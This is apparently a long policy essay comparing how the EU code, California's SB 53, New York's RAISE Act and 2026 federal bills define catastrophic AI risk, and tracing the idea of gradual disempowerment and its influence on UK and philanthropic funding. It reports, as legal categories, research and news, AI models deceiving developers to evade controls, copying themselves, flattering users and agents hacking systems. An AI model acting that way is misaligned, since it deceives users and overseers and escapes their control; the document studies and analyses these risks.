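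Under the RAISE Act, a developer's published plans need to address only catastrophes, but the developer may also have to report much smaller incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists loss of control of a model that causes any death or bodily injury, so one injured person can be enough to require a report. It also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

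### Three harms under three definitions

Suppose that between 2027 and 2037 companies, newspapers and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each of which does what its owner wants. Nobody dies or breaks the law, but by 2037 voters and workers have very little effect on how their society is run.

The EU's specified risk of loss of control doesn't cover this on a natural reading, since each owner can still shut down its own model, though a generous reading might cover a society too dependent on its models to shut them down. A signatory does have to consider risks to democratic processes and society as a whole when it compiles its list. It could then keep the risk because it would be hard to reverse and could spread through thousands of products, or drop it because people might lose influence to quite ordinary AI, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Either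 decision would be defensible. Torchio and Goodger say that companies must document how they reached it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duty in this case, because it involves no deaths, injuries or property damage, no single incident and none of the listed conduct. Deleting the "single incident" condition would therefore not bring gradual disempowerment under either law.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down hospital networks, kills 60 patients and destroys $3 billion worth of equipment. A developer who has signed the EU code must assess the risk of such an attack whether a person or an AI system directs it. In California and New York, the attack meets the legal definition of catastrophic risk if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't if a criminal gang supervises every step and uses the model as an expert adviser, because expert advice counts only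 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For the third case, suppose AI replaces five million office workers in three years. The EU code's examples include economic security, so a signatory must consider this risk, though the signatory still makes the decision. The risk meets the capability condition more easily than a slow loss of influence, since less capable models could not do the jobs. In California and New York, mass unemployment doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk, however many people lose their jobs, because lost wages are not damage to property and dismissing staff is not on the list of conduct.

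| Harm | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year loss of human influence | Must consider, may then drop | No duty | No duty |
| Large cyberattack | Must assess and measure | Duty if the model acts without meaningful oversight or evades control | Same as SB 53 |
| Mass displacement of workers | Must consider, may then drop | No duty | No duty |

### The case for a narrow definition

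A narrow definition is easier to enforce. Investigators can count the victims of one attack and trace it to one model. A decade of declining human influence would involve thousands of decisions and many developers, and a court could hardly say how much each had contributed. Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires, particularly if they face penalties. For similar reasons, one consideration in the second EU draft was whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess a risk. The chairs of the drafting group wanted the Commission to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they expected those rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

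Critics answer that a list confined to measurable risks leads companies to select risks from the list instead of investigating which risks exist. In the joint letter that CDT published, they argue that companies should have to look for risks, and that outside evaluators lose much of their value if they examine only the risks a company has already identified. They also doubt that other laws will cover what the code omits. CDT points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks.

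The argument for a narrow definition is strongest when a finding of risk can stop a release, as it can under the EU code. It is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require companies to publish and report. Adding a duty to describe how customers hand decisions to AI would be a relatively small burden on developers, and nobody would have to prove that a catastrophe was coming. Companies could respond to a vague duty with empty reassurance, though, so legislators would still need to specify some facts to report.

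The EU code shows that a law can cover both measurable and less measurable risks while treating them differently. It requires measurable levels for the four specified risks and accepts other criteria for the rest where such levels don't suit. A specified risk can still be hard to measure, but its place on the list gives companies a reason to work on it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies that signed the code have met in a Commission taskforce to discuss, among other things, how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four.

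### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft borrowed many provisions from the state laws but changed the definition of a critical safety incident. It would also have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, though without treating them as a catastrophic risk.

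The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the clause would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms. A narrow definition does more damage under such a clause because it can prevent other lawmakers from covering the risks it leaves out.

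*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that on 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which requires independent audits and transparency reports. The layoff disclosures were in the wider draft but not in this bill, so the provisions on the most advanced models moved forward first. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan supported the draft because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, so a demonstrated capability seems to have mattered more here than any list of risks.

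By December 2026 Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and it had two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would give the government this power without setting binding federal safety standards. The bills differ in what else they would require of a developer:

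| Bill | Main trigger or duty | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports | Risks that auditors can find in a model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Dangers that officials can identify before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Autonomous attacks of any size, and indirectly any harm that depends on speed |

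All three bills are much better suited to the cyberattack than to the slow loss of influence. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but no test of a single model can show whether voters will still matter in 2037. Liability for unintended actions wouldn't help with the loss of influence either, because the AI systems in that scenario do what their owners intend. The SAFE AI Act's possible limit on capability growth is the exception, because it could give workers and institutions more time to adapt even if legislators don't list unemployment or disempowerment as a risk.

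### Laws that follow other categories

Catastrophic risk is only one part of AI law. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals in the United States deal with bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. ZwillGen (2025) adds companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions to the list. The EU's AI Act has a separate set of duties for high-risk uses of AI, based on what people use a system for rather than how capable the model is.

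Non-consensual intimate images are a good test of whether leaving a harm off a catastrophe list leads to neglect. In March 2025, the third draft of the EU code made assessing this risk optional. An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban is much stricter than a duty to assess the risk would have been, and it supports the drafters' view that other laws could deal with such harms better.

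The drafters left discrimination off the compulsory list partly because the Act's rules for AI systems, including the duties for high-risk uses, were supposed to protect against it. But the amendment that introduced the nudification ban also postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, much of that protection will not apply.

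## How gradual disempowerment came to be counted as a risk

California and New York left a slow loss of human influence out of their definitions of catastrophic risk, although AI researchers had known of the idea for years. Paul Christiano described a version of it in *What failure looks like* in March 2019, more than six years before either state passed its law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* gave the idea its present name in January 2025, and by late 2026 the term had appeared in national news.

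### Getting what you can measure

Christiano described two failures that he thought more realistic than the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a hostile system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. One can end suddenly, when AI systems that seek influence break away from human control. The other, which he called "going out with a whimper", may happen without a sudden break.

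The slow failure arises because trial and error works well only for goals that people can measure soon afterwards. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to serve measurable goals much better than what people actually care about.

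In his account, companies pursue profit, which is a fair measure of value to customers until manipulating customers becomes more profitable. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers mislead them into thinking that their money has an effect. People fix such problems for a while, but the systems become too complicated for humans to understand, and then the repairs also depend on AI that pursues measurable targets. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time.

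Carlier, Clarke and Schuett included this scenario in their 2021 survey of specialists, so it was on at least one list of AI catastrophes well before 2025. But Christiano had presented it as a result of failing to align AI with what people want, so anyone who accepted that description could reasonably conclude that alignment research already covered it.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some definitions of existential risk exclude slow catastrophes, in which a series of events is terrible only when added up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

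The philosopher Kasirzadeh calls the usual view of existential risk from AI the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions gradually wear down a society's resilience until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

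The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind include biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy and political instability. Researchers had usually classed these as ethical or social risks, separate from existential ones. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the same harm can belong to both categories, and someone who works on misinformation may also be reducing existential risk.

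The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the lack of a defined threshold. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set critical levels for social risks and monitor them, but leaves evaluating those levels to others. Without such levels, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with many ordinary problems.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests as well as they have because they could not work without people. If so, these systems could stop serving people when machines do the same work better or more cheaply.

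Companies have needed workers, and workers with wages have been their customers, so growth has usually made ordinary people better off. States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Culture has depended on people too, since an idea that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. As AI takes over these roles, managers and officials come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who keep people involved lose ground to competitors who replace them.

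This argument differs from both earlier ones because it doesn't depend on an AI system that seeks power, a person who wishes anyone harm, or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

| Account | What drives the loss | Does it need a sudden event? | Would aligned AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow failure | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure | No | Largely, since it follows from a failure of alignment |
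| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken society | Yes, a final shock | Only partly, since people could still misuse AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions no longer need people | No | Not necessarily |

The clearest example from Kulveit and colleagues is a state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on its citizens' labour, which would change the government's incentives. For comparison, suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from company profits (the figures are invented). If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses about $8 billion. It also has a financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax.

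Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government raises $10 billion from workers and $90 billion from AI profits. The same protest costs it $1 billion. Spending on schools now brings little financial return. Citizens can still vote, but the government loses much less revenue by ignoring them between elections. A large AI company that threatens to move abroad can expect ministers to listen.

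Voters could respond by taxing AI more heavily or protecting jobs. But companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. AI may also give the state unusual power over what citizens read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think people might see the problem and still fail to stop it, because losing influence over one system makes it harder to repair the others.

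The nearest existing cases are states that depend on oil revenue, many of which give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception: it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

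### Would truthful advisers prevent it?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), which he described as very rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson made a detailed case against the argument. If developers solve alignment, he argues, the heads of governments and AI companies will have superintelligent assistants that can truthfully warn them when they are about to lose control. Only a few dozen people run the leading companies and countries, and Davidson doesn't see why they would all ignore the warning or fail to agree on a response.

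He also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might increase their effective control by helping them get what they want. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales similarly separates the questions by assuming that AI systems gain substantial power and then asking whether people would lose theirs.

One reply is that people may not want truthful advice. An AI that respects its users' preferences will presumably avoid questioning their cherished beliefs if they don't want it to. Davidson develops this reply himself by imagining about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms that sell products based on their models. Most customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down what humanity is losing. A few firms sell truthful AI, but everyone else treats its warnings as attacks. Davidson found this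 story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He thinks AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

Another reply is that advice can itself create dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for this, which in simplified notation is

D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)]

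V(alone) is what a person could have achieved at the start without an AI adviser. E[V(advised)] is the expected value of the course they are on after taking its advice for some time. Both are measured against the goals the person started with, so an adviser can't improve the score by changing what its user wants.

Suppose someone could have reached 60 alone. If good advice takes them to 75, the index is −15, a gain. If they come to rely on an adviser that serves them badly and end up at 50, the index is 10, a loss. In the model, the more a person's choices follow the adviser's messages, the less they can achieve by ignoring it, even if their goals never change.

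The baseline stays at 60 even though unused skills decay. Someone whose unaided ability had fallen to 40 would still show a loss of 10, although taking the adviser away would make things worse. The index also treats willingness to follow advice as a single number, when the same person might trust an AI completely about tax and not at all about marriage. It defines the loss but doesn't show that anyone has suffered it.

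The adviser objection also depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the president personally, the country has moved some way towards dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system faithfully served the group operating it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by thezvi, similarly treats alignment as the first of two problems, the second being how to keep people in control when AI outperforms them at nearly everything.

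### Owners, voters and kings

Davidson also objects that humans would still control wealth if AI replaced all workers. Wages would disappear, but human shareholders would keep their shares and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned income of their own, governments could tax away more than half of it. People with money would also still decide which films, news and companions to pay for. On this view, a small number of people would become extremely powerful, which is bad but isn't the disempowerment of humanity.

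Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He therefore considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to look at those two risks rather than an important third risk.

Defenders of the argument answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Without a job, someone who lives entirely on investments cannot recover from losing them. Defenders also doubt that consumers can keep culture in check, because culture largely shapes what consumers want.

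Both sides have used the British monarchy as an example. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government sets or spends them, so formal authority can long outlast real power. But English kings lost that power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, not through a quiet drift. The example is better evidence of what the end state of disempowerment could look like than of how it would happen.

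If Davidson's objection is right, a list of risks that already names misalignment and concentrated power needs no separate line for gradual disempowerment, and adding one could inflate people's estimates through partition dependence. But the usual remedies for concentrated power, such as preventing coups and breaking up monopolies, are meant to stop someone from gathering it. They would do less about thousands of separate decisions to replace staff, even if those decisions left a few shareholders in charge. That seems a good enough reason to list gradual disempowerment separately, as long as nobody adds its probability to the others as if the risks were mutually exclusive.

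Matthew Barnett replied to Kulveit's forum post about the paper on the day it appeared, asking whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison has some force if AI systems have interests that matter morally, but it is much weaker if they don't, because the aristocracy's decline benefited other humans. Duvenaud worries about a culture that finds this kind of reasoning persuasive. He imagines a future in which supporting a "legacy human" seems irresponsible because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seem morally superior.

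### Resistance and the starting point

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies sliding towards disaster with almost no resistance, through feedback loops that only make things worse. Jedlička argues that in practice people notice what a technology is doing to them, debate what it means and organise against it, and that some resist simply because they feel pressured. Jedlička expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse, and thinks the fear of advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives.

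A warning can also affect whether its prediction comes true. Jedlička cites the example of a bank that fails because customers believe it will. A forecast of disempowerment could instead make disempowerment less likely if it led people to defend their influence.

Events in 2026 support part of this criticism, since Americans turned against data centres and legislators proposed banning superintelligence. But resistance may fail. Christiano had expected the public to push for reform, mostly in badly aimed ways, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose to those who do not. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to doubt that it would end in disempowerment. Major social conflict is also a serious harm in itself, which accounts of quiet decline tend to omit.

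The argument may also overstate how well institutions serve people now. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wanted a company to switch off a data centre might not succeed. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the theory assumes institutions are aligned with people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If public understanding has already deteriorated too far, people may not recognise the problem or be able to coordinate a response.

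Kulveit and colleagues need only show that AI threatens whatever alignment exists, so the objection doesn't defeat their main claim. But it does affect the remedies, because keeping people in their present roles would preserve less influence than it seems to, and some institutions would need repair first.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) describes how human deliberation could come to look slow and expensive if AI systems allocate public resources to whatever is attracting the most attention. Institutions would then delegate more, people would lose the skills to judge the results, and eventually nobody could effectively challenge them. Sahoo calls this the primary mechanism of disempowerment. That is a strong claim, and the reasoning behind it has little evidence, but it shows how focusing on salient problems could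 contribute to one that is hard to see.

### From a paper to the national news

In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading conferences, published a version of the argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view, so its acceptance shows that reviewers thought the argument was worth discussing.

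*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 30 July 2025) mentioned a "small but growing literature" on the subject. GideonF was working in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and was mentored by four of the original paper's authors, so some of the literature's early growth came from people who worked with them.

In August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* added the idea to a wider taxonomy under the name "gradual loss of control", which it classifies as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together. Its definition resembles Kasirzadeh's, in which harms accumulate until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But its flowchart follows an economic version of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. The category therefore combines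 two different theories, and the flowchart leaves out the case where people stay prosperous but lose influence.

80,000 Hours interviewed Duvenaud on 21 August 2025. In his summary, Rob Wiblin put Duvenaud's probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is far broader than extinction.

Official use has been more cautious. The UK Government Office for Science mentioned the idea in its June 2026 scenarios but did not give it a separate scenario. Online writers were less cautious, and *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a forum post from the same year, calls gradual disempowerment "one of the central failure modes of advanced AI".

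National coverage came on 19 October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which quotes a researcher calling the scenario "a civilization-scale problem". Jacob Coxon's resignation post, about six weeks earlier, may have made editors more interested in other AI doom scenarios, but the timing alone doesn't show that. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, also held a fellowship from a nonprofit that pays for journalism about AI, and that funding may have helped produce the article.

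Two smaller outlets followed within a day. Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) emphasised people handing over their thinking, and its headline suggests something closer to mind control than to a change in what governments need. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) was more careful and called the wider loss of influence a possible future, "not a measured outcome".

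### Measurements and proposals

Gradual disempowerment is difficult to measure partly because of its definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which counts permanent disempowerment as an outcome distinct from extinction, defines it as people having lost meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. The paper suggests scoring influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any score involves a judgment about whose influence matters and over what. A score of 0.2 would indicate that a country had a serious problem, but not whether the loss was permanent.

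The largest measurement so far, Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), concerns individuals. Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find cases where the AI could undermine users' own judgment about what to believe, value or do. They reported that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. The full paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), counts following an AI's advice as disempowerment only if the advice leaves people with a distorted view of reality, or with judgments and actions that are not authentically their own.

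*Who's in Charge?* connects these cases to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. If teams of people and AI express values that people working alone would not, and still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work will serve those values. The new term therefore influenced how researchers interpreted their measurements, though companies already had reasons to study chatbots that mislead or flatter users. The study can't show whether institutions are changing, because a person could get honest, useful answers from a chatbot every day even if their government no longer needed its citizens.

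EconoTimes reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. Job titles alone don't show whether these employees have lost influence, which depends on how often they overrule the AI and what happens when they do.

Kulveit and colleagues had asked for research to distinguish helpful AI from AI that displaces people, find the points beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and test remedies. About a year and a half later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define the problem, even within military AI alone. It suggested that studies following the same systems over time might detect a loss of control before the worst effects, but reported no results.

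This matters for another of Davidson's objections, that society can wait to respond. He argues that a takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas a gradual problem will become easier to understand as it develops, and people will have better AI to help them with it. That is a sensible way to set priorities if somebody is tracking the problem, but without agreed measures, nobody would know when to respond.

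Apart from grants, naming the risk has led to more definitions than policies. One of the more concrete proposals is Davidson's, in which the state would tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the yearly returns. Citizens would have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget, but they would still rely on the state to protect their assets.

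## Whether framing moved grants and public institutions

Gradual disempowerment has spread from a research paper to the national news, but that doesn't show that anyone spent money or changed a public body because of it. The same goes for extinction, misuse and every other way of framing the risks from AI. Three tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

- Timing: the framing came before the decision.
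- Reuse: the decision divides up the problem in the same way, for example in an office's remit or the headings of a grant programme.
- Rival causes: elections, incidents, lobbying and other events do not explain the decision as well.

A framing can have caused a decision only if it came first, but that order alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the decision uses the framing's categories, though a funder and an essayist may both have taken their categories from the same researchers. Other possible causes are the hardest to judge, because an incident may prompt a decision while an existing category determines what kind of decision it is. The best evidence is an explicit link, such as a minister citing a particular report.

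### The Bletchley summit and a new institute

Two public statements in 2023 made the loss of human control over AI a political issue. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and individual countries could address them better. The summit passes the tests on timing and reuse. But the organisers of an international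 meeting have a separate reason to focus on global risks, so the agenda doesn't show that officials thought present harms unimportant.

The AI Safety Institute, which the government launched on the summit's last day, is a more complicated case. It grew out of a taskforce that had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The taskforce therefore began before the statement on extinction but after the call for a pause. The summit's discussions did not produce the institute either, since the prime minister had announced it on 26 October, a week before the launch, as Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

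Ministers set out four priorities for its early tests in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

- AI that could help people carry out cyberattacks, acquire weapons or spread disinformation
- effects on society, such as bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- weaknesses in the safeguards around AI systems
- loss of control, including AI that deceives its operators or copies itself

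The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed a similar range of risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK had other reasons to create the institute. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the government hoped that safer AI would lead more people to use it. Neither reason explains why the institute would test whether a model can copy itself. Loss of control had been central to the debate about existential risk for years, so its place among the four priorities is good evidence that the framing had influence. Effects on society were also on the list, so the framing had not pushed them out.

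Donelan also warned in the foreword that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but that risk does not appear by name in any of the four priorities.

### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025 Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change".

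That is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 priorities, which included bias, unless it had never done much work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, came close to saying this when he said the institute had focused on security from the start.

Outsiders interpret the change differently. Meyer (2025) calls it a significant change in the UK's approach to AI safety in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* describes it as a turn towards defence and national security. The OECD describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security, although both had been in scope since 2023.

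Kyle explained the decision more fully ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that other programmes in the department, including a competition for research on fairness, would deal with bias. The examples in the press release had all been crimes and attacks, but in the letter Kyle also cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. The minister's account of what the institute is for therefore drew directly on an expert report.

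Fear of extinction probably did not push bias out of the institute's remit. The extinction framing came before the change, but the announcement used the categories of national security and crime. The change also has strong rival explanations. The Labour government that had replaced the institute's Conservative founders wanted economic growth. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports Kyle's remark that the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", along with a new partnership with Anthropic. In the same week, the UK declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

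The new word spread within government. In 2026 the Government Office for Science renamed the safety factor in its scenarios "Security". It is less clear what happened to the work on bias. In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and broke up the department that had kept that work. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists where responsibility for online safety and disinformation policy moved, but does not mention the programmes on bias.

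### What the UK paid for

Grants show priorities better than names do. In May 2024 the UK government announced £8.5 million for "systemic safety", research on protecting the institutions and services that are adopting AI. The first phase provided £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each of about 20 projects, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

More than 300 applicants competed for this money, and the institute announced the 20 winners under its new name. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists projects on disinformation, privacy, healthcare, courts and trade union training. The institute therefore still funded research on harms to society after its remit changed, at least in a programme it had already opened.

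The first fund created under the new name matched it more closely than the older programme did. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* describes £5 million for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, with the further aim of increasing AI adoption. The older programme continued while the newer one followed the new remit, which is what we would expect if the new category influenced funding.

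The institute's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, fits that pattern less well. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, in February 2026 it awarded grants for alignment research to 60 projects in eight countries from a fund of over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. The fund is nearly seven times the size of the first phase of the systemic safety grants. The examples given at the renaming did not include misalignment, but a year later research on it was receiving far more grant money than research on fraud or misuse had received from the Challenge Fund.

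Existential-risk framing passes the tests on timing and reuse here, because alignment had long been its main research topic. But the government justified the spending mostly as a way to build public trust, which it expected to increase the use of AI. OpenAI also contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities and the Canadian and Australian institutes. AI companies have a commercial interest in systems that follow instructions, and less obvious reasons to fund research on how their products affect trade unions. The larger sum therefore partly reflects which risks attract outside money.

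The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

In October 2026 the Treasury announced a much bigger package in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI. Including £130 million for two cybersecurity programmes, security received £415 million of the £621 million itemised, or two thirds, according to *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

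These categories closely match the risks that AI companies test for, and the companies' lists came first. But incidents explain the cybersecurity money at least as well as those lists do. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions later headlines about AI agents hacking governments and about terrorists trying to use language models.

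The case for the companies' influence is stronger for biosecurity. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, and EconoTimes reports that up to £200 million of resources will come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies already had thresholds for biological weapons in their safety frameworks, and they would have had less reason to co-fund a lab for a danger they didn't track. The institute also depends on the companies for its tests, since it has no legal power to make them share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

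### What private funders asked for

Philanthropic funders' calls for proposals show which categories they use before they spend any money. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call's topics concerned how to test, understand and control models, so a project on why governments might stop needing their citizens would not have fitted easily.

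The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a funding call, run with Macroscopic Ventures, that offers about $10 million for work on countries other than the United States and China. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Its five headings cover recognising what is at stake, building leverage, using leverage to make AI safer, helping the great powers coordinate and growing the field. The call deals with concentrated power mainly between countries, but citizens could also lose influence over their own government, even one with plenty of leverage abroad.

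The Foresight Institute comes closer to addressing the concentration of power in general. It justifies its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* by the danger that AI will centralise computing power, talent and decision-making. The nodes are a network of local hubs, beginning with San Francisco and Berlin, where researchers can get grants, computing power and office space. This resembles the shared-defence scenario in the institute's own *AI Pathways*. Because the institute wrote both, the resemblance may reflect an existing preference for decentralisation rather than the scenario's influence on funding.

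Other foundations use categories based on present harms. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced that they intended to give more than $200 million to work on such harms.

| Funding | Date | Amount | Category | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten American philanthropies | November 2023 | Over $200m | Present harms | A pledge with no timetable |
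| UK systemic safety grants | From 2024 | £4m, of £8.5m planned | Social resilience | Public programme, small projects |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2025 | About $40m | Technical AI safety | Expected spending, not awards |
| UK Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5m | Misuse and critical systems | Overlaps with resilience |
| UK Alignment Project | Awarded February 2026 | Over £27m | Alignment | Pooled from governments, companies and charities |
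| Astralis Foundation | Closed October 2026 | About $10m | Middle powers | Covers power between countries more than within them |
| Foresight Institute | Closed October 2026 | No total given | Decentralised science and safety | Combines AI safety with other science |

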